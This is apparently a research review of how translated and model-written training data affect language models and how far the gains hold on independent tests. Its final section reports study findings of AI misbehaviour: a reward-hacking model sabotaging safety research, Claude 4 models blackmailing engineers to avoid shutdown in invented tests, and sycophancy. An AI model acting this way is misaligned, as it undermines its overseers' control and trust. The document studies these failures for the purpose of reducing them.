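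*On The Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained With Back-Translation* (Edunov, Ott and colleagues, 2019) compares programs trained with and without these extra pairs. Some test inputs were originally written in the source language, and others were human translations from the target language. The table shows how much back-translation changed BLEU scores and human ratings. BLEU measures how many word sequences the output shares with a reference translation. Professional translators gave the human ratings, which are in units of each rater's standard deviation.

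| Direction | BLEU, original input | BLEU, translated input | Human rating, original input | Human rating, translated input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | −1.4 | +7.6 | +0.13 | +0.11 |
| German to English | −1.7 | +5.7 | +0.10 | +0.07 |
| English to Russian | +0.6 | +10.1 | +0.31 | +0.10 |
| Russian to English | −2.6 | +8.5 | +0.25 | +0.09 |

The professional translators preferred the program's output for both translated and original sentences, and by a wider margin for original ones. Its BLEU scores, however, improved only on translated input, which is what it was trained on but not what people usually want to translate. Judged by BLEU alone, the synthetic data would seem to hide a gap.

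Edunov and colleagues also had people translate the original test sentences into the other language and back. Both programs scored much higher on these versions, by 6.0 to 11.5 BLEU points for the one trained without back-translation and 6.4 to 12.1 for the one trained with it. Translated input was therefore easier for both programs, and back-translation added little to that advantage.

Their explanation is that when the input is original, the reference is itself a translation. Back-translation made the output more like natural German or Russian but no more like translationese, so BLEU did not register the improvement. Native speakers who compared the English-to-Russian outputs without seeing the English found the back-translation program's output more fluent 37% of the time and the other program's 21% of the time.

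Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2019), in *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, recommended leaving translated input out of such tests. The input is then realistic, but the references are translations, so BLEU would still not have shown this gain.

The models trained with back-translation also had far more data. For English to German, the developers added 226 million German sentences to 5 million sentence pairs, so the real German text may account for much of the benefit. When a developer instead translates English training data into German, the model learns to write German from translations rather than from real German text.

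### How translation makes a test easier

*Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2020) studied a task in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. XNLI, a standard test for this task, consists of English sentence pairs that professionals translated into 14 languages, one sentence at a time.

A translator who sees "She quit her job in May" and "She quit her job" separately might write *dejó su trabajo* in one and *renunció a su empleo* in the other. The first sentence still implies the second, but the translations share fewer words than the originals. Models trained on English pairs tend to treat shared words as a sign of implication. One such model labeled only 27% of the translated pairs as implications, although a third of them were. A model trained on machine-translated pairs relies less on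 shared words, so it does better on the translated test.

To find out whether the improvement extended to ordinary Spanish, Artetxe and colleagues had native speakers create 2,490 new pairs in Spanish and professionals translate them into English. The table shows the accuracy of one multilingual model.

| Training data | XNLI, translated into Spanish | New pairs, original Spanish | New pairs, translated into English |
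|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | 85.5% | 81.0% | 77.5% |
| Translated into Spanish | 87.5% | 81.3% | 78.4% |
| Translated into Finnish | 87.1% | 81.1% | 78.3% |

Translated training data helped on both translated tests but made almost no difference on the original Spanish test. Finnish training data helped on the Spanish XNLI test nearly as much as Spanish data, so the benefit came mostly from training on translations, whatever the language.

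Artetxe and colleagues acknowledge that relying less on shared words could be an improvement in itself. Training on Finnish translations raised accuracy from 67.3% to 77.8% on English pairs designed to mislead models that rely on shared words, but lowered it from 78.4% to 64.3% on pairs that test knowledge of opposites.

### Native and translated instructions

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, compared instructions that volunteers wrote in Spanish, Russian and Chinese with equal numbers translated from English. One set of translations came from Google Translate and another from the language model Command R. The table gives average scores for the four largest models they trained, with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

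| Test | Origin of the test | Native instructions | Google translations | Command R translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TyDi QA, questions about articles | Written in Russian | 33.3 | 28.9 | 32.6 |
| CMMLU, exam questions | Written in Chinese | 58.0 | 55.3 | 55.8 |
| MMLU, exam questions | Translated | 49.2 | 48.2 | 48.4 |
| MGSM, school mathematics | Translated | 33.9 | 34.5 | 32.5 |
| XQuAD, answers from a passage | Translated | 29.8 | 21.0 | 22.3 |
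| Open-ended questions, rated 1 to 5 by GPT-4 Turbo | Translated | 3.9 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

Translated and native instructions gave similar results on translated MMLU and MGSM, so a developer who used only those tests would miss the differences that appeared on others. The difference was 2 to 3 points on the Chinese exam, and the largest differences were on two translated tests in which the model has to write out an answer instead of choosing one. The form of a test therefore mattered at least as much as whether it was translated. Scores on a professionally translated MMLU were close to those on the machine-translated version.

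The result for open-ended questions is hard to interpret. The large difference appeared when GPT-4 Turbo judged answers to translated questions. On the same questions, native instructions had only a slight advantage when Command R+ was the judge. They had no advantage on questions that people had written in the three languages. Chen and colleagues point out that nobody outside the companies knows what data these judges were trained on.

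Translated instructions could be worse because the translation is poor or because the English originals cover the wrong subjects. To separate these causes, Chen and colleagues translated the native instructions into English and back, which adds translation errors but keeps the subject matter. On the Chinese exam, all five models did better with the back-translated instructions than with ones translated from English, by 2 points on average. The Russian results were mixed. So missing local content seems to do more harm than translation errors, at least in Chinese.

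Chen and colleagues also tried a learning rate a hundred times lower. They conclude that measures like this can close the gap between native and translated instructions on structured tests, but not on tests that require writing. Their XQuAD scores don't support the claim about writing, since models trained on the two kinds of instructions scored within 0.8 points of each other at the lower rate. When training changes a model so little, the choice of instructions may hardly matter.

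### General and local knowledge

MMLU has about 14,000 exam questions in 57 subjects, all originally in English. Reviewers for *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) examined 2,850 of them and found that 28% require knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of those that require geographic knowledge, 84.9% concern North America or Europe. Even a perfect Swahili translation of MMLU would still contain questions about American law and history.

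Singh and colleagues also found that the rankings of 14 models changed more on the culturally sensitive questions than on the others, averaging 5.7 changes per language against 3.4. They counted changes from the ranking on all 2,850 questions. Since 72% of those questions are not culturally sensitive, the overall ranking was bound to agree more closely with the ranking on that larger group.

Whether a translated test is a good substitute depends on what the developer wants to measure. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) gave 29 models translated MMLU questions and tests originally written in five Nordic and Baltic languages. They checked whether the translated score helped predict the native one beyond what model size and reading ability in the language did. It clearly helped in four of seven comparisons. It helped most on a set of Swedish university entrance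 and professional exams, where it explained another 13% of the variation between models. It added nothing significant for questions about Swedish people and events, but that was also the only test without answer options, so the format could be part of the reason.

The same division appears when researchers vary the training data. In *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) translated about 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English web text into 36 languages. They trained some small language models on the translations and others on the same amount of native web text. The models trained on translations scored about 15% higher on average across standard tests in five languages.

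In Norwegian, whether translated or native training text worked better depended on the test. Models trained on translations did better on Norwegian versions of two English tests of common sense and elementary science. Models trained on native text did better at completing Norwegian idioms and answering quiz questions from Norway's public broadcaster, and they kept that lead throughout training. Translation evidently carries over reasoning and facts that are much the same everywhere, but it can't supply idioms and local facts that the English text never contained.

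The 15% gain may also have little to do with translation. Idahl and colleagues chose English text that a program had rated high-quality, and the native text had not been filtered as strictly. As they acknowledge, the better source could explain the entire gain. They also trained each model only once.

A language model rated text from models trained on translations at least as fluent as text from models trained on native data. But human raters more often preferred the native-data models in five of six languages, the reverse of what happened with back-translation. The human evidence is weak because there were only 482 judgments, half of them in Swedish.

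Even the best models still have gaps in local knowledge. *INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) collected exam questions written in 44 languages. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) expanded the set to 91 languages and separated questions about widely documented regional facts from questions about facts found mainly in local sources, such as details of traditional instruments or folk practices. A language model sorted the questions and agreed with human annotators on 76% of a sample. Four commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 83.8% on the widely documented facts and 69.3% on the local ones. They scored 6 to 12 points higher on the local questions in the original language than in English translation. The models may recall such facts more easily in the local language, or the translations may have lost something.

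Tests written in the language have limits too. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) found that CMMLU scores had a correlation of 0.68 with human judgments of models in Chinese, compared with 0.47 and 0.49 for two translated versions of MMLU. But *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) found a negative correlation between INCLUDE scores and users' preferences. An exam mostly measures recall, and a model that knows many local facts can still write awkwardly.

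### Languages with much less text

Spanish, Chinese and Swedish all have plenty of text, so these studies show the effects of translation but are weaker evidence that it helps where text is scarce. Basque is a better test because it has about a thousandth as much text on the web as English. In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025) trained 17 versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different combinations of real Basque text, English instructions and Basque translations of those instructions. Nearly 1,700 Basque speakers then asked the models their own questions and compared the answers.

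Real Basque text helped most, raising accuracy by up to 12 points and the score from human comparisons by more than 300. On the usual scale for such scores, a 300-point lead means winning about 85% of comparisons. The gains were largest when the model was trained without Basque instructions, which suggests that translated instructions can replace part of the benefit of real text. But the program that translated them was trained on the same 4.3 million Basque documents. A 70-billion-parameter version trained without Basque instructions performed nearly as well as the leading commercial models of the time.

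Other projects start from real text in the language or add it to translated data. *LuxIT* (2025) avoided translation by having a language model write instructions from Luxembourgish texts. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) combined translated instructions with native and bilingual material because its developers did not consider translations a substitute for native text.

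Checking the quality of such data is difficult even with native speakers. In the Wolof project, two native speakers rated 50 translated sentences. For LuxIT, native speakers rated 100 examples but agreed slightly less than they would by chance (a kappa of −0.019, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The developers attribute this to rating instructions that left too much room for interpretation.

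The languages with the least text may have no suitable test. Idahl and colleagues' collection contains about 180 times as much Maltese text as the largest comparable native collection, but they have not verified that it improves models in languages like Maltese.

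## Does model-written data teach language models skills that hold on independent tests?

Translated text starts from something a person wrote, but developers also have language models write training data from scratch, usually to give one model (the student) abilities that a stronger one (the teacher) already has. The teacher may answer a list of prompts, rewrite existing documents, or invent problems and solve them. A program or another model then discards some of the output, such as solutions with a wrong final answer, and the student trains on the rest.

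Suppose the teacher explains in a numbered list that bromine boils at 59 °C, which is 138 °F. The student may learn to write numbered lists, which is a style. It may learn bromine's boiling point, a fact that won't help with chlorine. Or it may learn to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, a procedure that works for any temperature. A test that rewards style can therefore show a large gain even when the student has learned no facts or procedures.

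### Imitating a chatbot

In 2023, several teams fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that these models came close to matching ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by fine-tuning models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, mostly on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers compared one fine-tuned model's answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the fine-tuned model's answers as equal or better.

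The imitation models did no better than the models they started from on tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions about subjects covered in Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 31.

| Added training data | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Factual questions and answers written by ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |

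The imitators had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the base model also used a list 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the most heavily trained imitator and 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. The crowd workers lacked the expertise and time to catch confidently stated errors. GPT-4's judgments of the answers showed the same trends as theirs.

Style may also explain some of the drop in the second row. Correct answers in Natural Questions are only a few words long, while the conversations teach a model to write paragraphs. Style may explain some of the gain in the last row too. ChatGPT wrote those 6,000 questions in the style of ten examples from the benchmark's own validation set, so they may have taught the expected form of answer as well as facts. The copied style did make the imitators' text less toxic on an independent test.

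Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a modest amount of fine-tuning mainly helps a model use what it already knows. Later work on reasoning fits that view, though its results were much better. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them step-by-step solutions, written by its R1 model, that reached the right answer. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 72.6% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high school students. The same base model scored 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error instead of on R1's solutions.

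A worked solution shows a procedure, and the base model had already seen a lot of mathematics. People wrote the AIME problems, so the test doesn't reflect R1's habits. But the competition was held before the training, so some of its problems or solutions may have been in the training data.

### Long documents

Questions about very long documents are expensive for people to write, so developers often generate them. In *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2024) used such data to extend two models from documents of 8,000 tokens to 32,000. The three tasks were finding the one passage among many that answers a question (MDQA), connecting three facts from different passages (MuSiQue), and naming the two documents that support a statement (SummHay).

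For each task, the researchers made several synthetic versions that varied in how realistic the important facts and the surrounding text were. The most artificial version consisted of lists or tables of random four-character codes to look up, with no ordinary language. The table shows F1 on the original tasks for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | MDQA | MuSiQue | SummHay |
|---|---|---|---|
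| None | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Random codes | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Best synthetic version | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| Original training data | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.81 |

Training on the best synthetic data produced 95% of the gain from training on the original data on SummHay and 83% on MuSiQue, but only about 11% on MDQA. More realistic data was not always better. On MDQA, the most realistic synthetic version lowered the score to 0.31, while replacing real names with made-up codes gave the best result. With real names, a model may answer from memory instead of searching the text.

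The two successes look less impressive because the original tasks also contain artificial text. A language model wrote the SummHay documents. Zhao and colleagues lengthened the MuSiQue documents by repeating a few sentences such as "The grass is green", and they used the same sentences as filler in their best synthetic version. Only MDQA tests the model on long stretches of text that people wrote, and the synthetic data hardly helped there.

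To explain the differences, Zhao and colleagues looked at attention heads, the parts of a language model that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Llama 3 has 1,024 of them at this size. A retrieval head is one that, when the model copies a word of the answer, puts most of its weight on that word in the document. The retrieval score of a head h is

S_h = |G_h ∩ y| / |y|

where y is the set of tokens in the answer and G_h is the set of tokens that the head retrieved. If the answer has four tokens and the head retrieved three of them, its score is 0.75. For SummHay, where the answer is only a pair of document numbers, the researchers counted heads that focused on the supporting text instead.

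After training on the original MuSiQue data, 129 heads scored above zero. After training on the best synthetic version, 112 did, including 66% of the 129. Zhao and colleagues compared this percentage with F1 across all the training sets. For Llama 3, the rank correlation was 1.00 on SummHay, 0.75 on MuSiQue and 0.22 on MDQA. For Mistral, the other model, the correlations on the same datasets were 0.82, 0.40 and 0.16.

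These correlations cover only six to nine training sets per task, including the original data, which by definition overlaps completely with itself. Without the original data, the correlations for Llama 3 fall to 0.60 on MuSiQue and about −0.1 on MDQA. Overlap is therefore a poor predictor on MDQA, the task where a developer would most need one.

Another experiment tested whether these heads affect the answers. The researchers gave the same document to a model trained on the original data and a model trained on synthetic data, then copied the output of selected heads from the first model into the second. Copying 71 heads that both kinds of training had recruited raised the MDQA score of the model trained on random codes from 0.48 to 0.73, while copying 71 random retrieval heads raised it only to 0.50. So training on the codes had recruited useful heads but hadn't taught the model to use them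 well on ordinary text. The effect was much less consistent on MuSiQue, where copying shared heads lowered some scores.

### Mathematics problems

Generated data suits mathematics because programs can check many of the answers. GSM8K, a public collection of school word problems, was for years a common test of mathematical skill. A high score could come from skill, from having seen the test problems, or from training on close imitations of them.

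*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced GSM1k, a new set of problems in the style of GSM8K. Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The drop tended to be larger for models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's problems, which suggests that these models had trained on some of those problems. But the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop, and even the most overfitted models could solve many of the new problems.

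Later that year, in *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh and colleagues turned GSM8K problems into templates and varied the names and numbers, which lowered most models' scores. Adding one irrelevant but plausible sentence lowered accuracy by up to 65%. A model that has fully learned a procedure should pass both tests, but irrelevant information can mislead people too, so failing the second test is weaker evidence of memorisation.

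Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, published in January 2024, is better evidence that generated problems can teach a skill. A program drew random geometric figures and applied fixed rules of deduction to them, producing about 100 million theorems with proofs. A language model trained on these proofs learned to suggest extra points and lines, which the rules could not do.

The test was 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The deduction program solved 14 of them alone and 25 with the language model's suggestions. The test was independent of the generator because people had written the problems for human contestants. The rules of geometry are also the same in random figures as in Olympiad problems, but in other fields generated and real problems rarely match so exactly. A developer can use a checker to confirm that a solution is right, but not to find out whether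 the generated problems resemble the ones people need solved.

### Rewriting the web

Model-written text can also enter training much earlier, in pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The usual measure is the loss, the average of −ln p over a test text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If p is always 1/8, the loss is 2.08.

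In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters to compare ordinary web text with two kinds of synthetic text. A 7-billion-parameter model produced the first kind by rephrasing web pages, as clear prose or as questions and answers, and the second by writing new textbook chapters on topics drawn from the web. The researchers then measured the trained models' loss on Wikipedia articles and 14 other collections of English text, none of which came from the generator.

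| Training text | Result compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| All rephrased | No better |
| One-third rephrased | Same loss 5 to 10 times faster, with large amounts of data |
| All textbook-style | Notably worse |
| Two-thirds textbook-style | Worse |
| One-third textbook-style | Better after about 20 billion tokens |

Rephrasing probably works better because each rephrased page keeps the varied information of its source, while a textbook chapter contains only what the generator produces from a short outline. Kang and colleagues see signs of model collapse in the textbook results but not in the other results.

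The speed-up is harder to interpret than the ranking. The web text was unfiltered, so rephrasing also cleaned it up. A comparison with well-filtered web text would have shown how much of the benefit came from the cleaning. The prompt for clear prose also asked for a style like Wikipedia's, and the test included Wikipedia.

Kang and colleagues found that the best share of rephrased text was about 30%. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) found the best results with 60 to 80% synthetic text, which raised its overall score from 13.8 to 16.8. The two studies' results also differ on generator size. Kang and colleagues got better data from a generator with 8 billion parameters than from one with 3 billion, but no further gain from one with 70 billion. The 2026 study found almost no benefit above 1 billion for most prompts. These results don't necessarily conflict, because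 the 2026 study used other prompts and measured performance by a score instead of the loss on ordinary text. Its best formats were structured teaching materials, which may prepare a model better for exam-style questions than for predicting web pages. It still found original web text essential for common sense and linguistic variety.

In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (May 2026), Yu and Xiong studied what to do when a developer runs out of training text. They gave a 1.1-billion-parameter model 2.2 billion tokens of web text, a tenth of the recommended amount. The usual solution is to train on the same text repeatedly. Their method, SynPro, adds rephrased versions of the text and versions recast as questions, summaries of key facts or chains of reasoning.

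SynPro trains its generator with reinforcement learning that rewards clear writing, faithfulness to the source and text that should help the student at its current stage. This training raised the share of the generator's recast texts that were faithful to their sources from 35% to 96%.

Yu and Xiong then measured the student's loss on two outside collections of text as well as on unseen text from the original source.

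| Test text | Repeated web text | SynPro | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source | 2.855 | 2.771 | 0.084 |
| C4, another web collection | 3.359 | 3.242 | 0.117 |
| The Pile, a mixed collection | 2.923 | 2.772 | 0.151 |

The reduction on The Pile means the model gave the correct next token about 16% more probability on average. The student improved more on the outside collections than on text from the original source, so the synthetic text did more than fit the student more closely to that source.

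Yu and Xiong also report that SynPro slightly outperformed training on plenty of fresh web text, averaging 55.8% against 55.6% on nine benchmarks. This result is less convincing because much of the synthetic text was in the form of questions and answers, which may have given SynPro an advantage on tests of that form. It was ahead on several question-answering tests, such as CommonsenseQA (45.9% against 40.6%), but behind on HellaSwag (49.2% against 52.6%), where the model has to pick the most natural continuation of a passage. The published losses don't include the model trained on fresh text, so readers can't use them to check the comparison.

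In a smaller experiment, Yu and Xiong built the generator from an earlier version of the student and kept 86% of the gain, so a more knowledgeable generator was not the main source of the new information. Some information still came from outside, through an instruction dataset and the models that graded the generator's output. But much of the benefit seems to come from presenting the same facts in more forms, which supports Finzi and colleagues' argument that a learner with limited computing power can gain from processing data it already has.

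### Judges related to the teacher

Many questions have no single correct answer, so developers often use another language model to judge a model's responses. If the judge is the teacher or a related model, it may score the student's responses higher because they resemble the teacher's. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured this bias.

They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers. Each of the three teachers then judged the students against each other on two public sets of questions. For students i and j, trained by teachers i and j, the bias is the average of

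(W_ii − A_i) / A_i and (W_jj − A_j) / A_j

where W_ii is student i's win rate according to its own teacher, and A_i is the average of its win rates according to the two teachers. Suppose each teacher gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other student 40%. Both averages are 50%, so the bias is 20%.

| Pair of teachers | Student: Mistral 7B | Student: Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
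| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

In the first row, the choice of judge could easily decide which student wins. GPT-4o and Llama may still be biased despite the low figures in the last row, because the measure detects only disagreement between judges. If both favoured the same style, the measure would show no bias.

Judging with a different model from the teacher's company reduced the bias but did not always remove it. With Mistral as the student and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash as teachers, the bias fell from 23.6% to 8.9% with closely related judges, and to 2.8% with judges from older generations. The bias also grew with the teacher's share of the training data, with no safe threshold.

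The judges could not reliably recognise their students' answers when asked, but a small classifier trained to do so picked the right student out of three 82% of the time. In a later test, Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove traces of style but keep the meaning. The rewriting lowered the bias for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. The bias was smallest for questions with definite answers, such as mathematics problems. For other questions, adjusting the judge's scores with a separate set of examples reduced a related measure of bias from 17.8 to 7.3, but instructing the judge to avoid the bias did not help.

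### Several generators instead of one

If a teacher model passes on its habits, training on answers from several teachers might dilute them. Schaffelder and Gatt tested this in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (November 2025), using about 15,000 prompts and answers written by people. They fine-tuned Llama models on the human answers, on answers from one Llama model, or on a mixture of answers from Llama and three other models.

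Both Llama models predicted unseen human answers better after training on the mixture than after training on Llama's answers alone. Mixing also reduced the models' preference for their own writing when they judged pairs of news summaries. The table shows how much more probability a judge gave to Llama's summaries than to others, on a scale where 0 means no preference. The ranges cover teachers of three sizes.

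| Fine-tuning data | Judge with 8 billion parameters | Judge with 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.258 | 0.238 |
| One generator | 0.193 | 0.122 to 0.179 |
| Four generators | 0.159 | 0.115 to 0.126 |
| People | −0.013 | 0.060 |

Using four generators helped a little, but human answers helped far more. The single generator was always a Llama model, so the mixture may have helped because it included non-Llama models, not because it used more generators. Training on answers from just one of the other models would have distinguished between these explanations. The study measured style and bias, not whether the student models became better at any task.

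A developer can also vary the output of a single generator. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, did this by changing the number of topics in the prompts for short stories and the number of near-duplicate questions about long texts. They trained models of three sizes and measured their loss on real stories and questions. More varied data generally lowered the loss, but the same amount of real data always lowered it further, even where the generated data was more varied. For the stories, greater variety also moved the generated data further from the real data. In mixtures of real and generated data, moderately varied generated examples helped if real examples were scarce, while highly varied ones did harm.

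## Does safety training on invented scenarios carry over to other situations?

Developers also use model-written data to teach language models how to behave in rare but serious situations. For example, an assistant that manages a company's email might learn that an engineer plans to shut it down, and find messages it could use to blackmail him. Almost no records of such cases exist, and developers don't want to wait for more, so they have a model write the scenarios. They then train on responses in which the assistant behaves well.

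They usually invent the tests too, for the same reason, so they rarely have a real test in the sense used so far. The best substitute is an invented test whose situations and format differ from those in the training data.

### Chat training and agentic tasks

Most safety training has used chat, in which a person asks for something and the model answers. In agentic tasks, the model uses tools and takes many steps on its own. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) tested whether safety training on chat carries over to agentic tasks.

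Anthropic researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from the company's production training. The model learned reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. It also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users. When it worked on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the project 12% of the time.

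MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the model standard safety training with chat-style prompts. Afterwards, it behaved well on chat-style tests but still misbehaved on agentic tasks. This contrast within one model shows a hidden gap unusually clearly, even though the agentic tasks were mostly invented too.

Three remedies did carry over to agentic tasks: preventing the reward hacking, making the safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable in that setting. Inoculation prompting reduced misbehaviour other than cheating by 75 to 90%, although the model still cheated on the coding tasks.

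Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found similar hidden gaps in other models. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with deliberate security flaws, which is known to make models misbehave on unrelated questions, and mixed in ordinary chat data to counter this. With 20% flawed code, the model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard test questions, but the rate was 22.3% when the prompts resembled the coding data. Training on 10,000 chat examples after the flawed code left a rate of 0.41% on code-like prompts, still about ten times the rate on standard ones.

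Dubiński and colleagues also found a limit to inoculation prompting. GPT-4.1 models trained this way on false answers to trivia questions still misbehaved when a test repeated the instruction from training. They did so 11.6% of the time if GPT-4.1 itself had written the false answers and 21.6% of the time if another model had. These were small fine-tuning experiments, not reinforcement learning like Anthropic's, and the researchers still consider such remedies potentially useful.

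Anthropic's Claude 4 models had an unintended gap of this kind. In invented agentic tests, they sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this largely to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. Further reinforcement learning reduced the behaviour, which counts against the other explanation the paper considers, that other training had encouraged it.

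One experiment kept the users' requests in the safety training unchanged but added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions. Although the model never needed the tools, its behaviour on the agentic tests improved slightly but significantly faster than with plain chat training. Format alone may therefore have caused part of the gap.

### Similar scenarios or broader principles

An obvious way to fill such a gap is to train on scenarios like those in the test. Kutasov and colleagues had a model write thousands of dilemmas in which an assistant could reach its goal by doing something unethical. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on transcripts in which the assistant declined. In another version, the responses also explained the ethical reasons for declining.

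They compared this with training on advice, where the user faces the dilemma and the assistant has no tools and only discusses what to do. The table gives the average rate of misaligned actions on three invented tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Added training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, assistant declines | 30 million | 15% |
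| Similar dilemmas, assistant declines and explains why | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on ten thousand examples of the right action in situations very similar to the three tests removed only about a third of the misbehaviour on them. Adding the reasons for the action worked far better. But training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in a broader set of automated audits, which tested other situations. The model trained on advice did best on the overall measure in those audits, although advice is much less like the three tests.

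Anthropic's released models fit this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas like those in the tests and had a blackmail rate near zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Distance from the test doesn't seem to make data better in itself, because the quality of the responses mattered at least as much as the kind of scenario. In the last step of making the advice data, Claude rewrote each response to agree more closely with its constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends the model to have. Without the rewriting, the advice data lowered misaligned actions only from 22% to 19%. The experiment doesn't completely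 separate the effect of response quality from that of the kind of scenario.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well, neither of which demonstrates a particular response. The stories weren't about blackmail, but training on a large collection of both kinds of text lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in models that otherwise had only generic fine-tuning. In a separate experiment, the benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

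In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about different sets of principles, then fine-tuned them all on the same examples. The models came to hold different values, which suggests that such documents can change what a model learns from later examples. This may explain why demonstrations alone carry over so unreliably, since there can be many different reasons for the same good action.

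### Sycophancy

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong, is much more common than blackmail and easier to test. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, tried to reduce it in Google's Flan-PaLM models, which had 8 to 540 billion parameters.

The researchers took labeled examples from 17 public language datasets and turned them into true or false claims, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. A program then put each claim into a template in which an invented professor introduces himself, says whether he agrees with the claim, and asks whether the model does. The professor's opinion is unrelated to whether the claim is true, so the model can't learn to answer correctly by following it.

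This works only if the model can tell whether the claims are true. If it can't, it learns from the examples to agree or disagree at random. Wei and colleagues therefore asked each model about the claims without the professor's opinion and discarded the claims it got wrong. Without this step, a model with 62 billion parameters behaved erratically after training.

"Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models" used two tests on subjects that were missing from its synthetic data. On questions of opinion, mostly about politics, philosophy and language research, the trained models repeated the user's view 4.7 to 10.0% less often. When the user claimed to believe an absurdly wrong sum, the larger models mostly agreed before training but were almost always right afterwards. The smallest model got worse and agreed with every false sum.

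Both tests covered different subjects from the training data but used the same format, in which an invented user gives a short introduction, reveals an opinion and then asks a multiple-choice question. All the sums were false, so a model that had only learned to disagree would have scored perfectly on them. Wei and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

Later work used more varied tests. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an automated system that reduced sycophancy, political bias and a type of jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to comply with a harmful request) on tests aimed at those failures. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is the most informative follow-up. Nearly all of its methods against sycophancy trained a model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on Wei and colleagues' work. The leading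 method also reduced sycophancy in multi-turn conversations where the user keeps pushing back, which is better evidence that such training can carry over to another format.

### Automated researchers

That study covered ten failures, including sycophancy, deception, hallucination, power seeking and obeying instructions hidden in a document (prompt injection). For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, so most methods used text the small model had written itself.

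The agents tried to raise scores on three to five benchmarks per failure, without seeing the test questions. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

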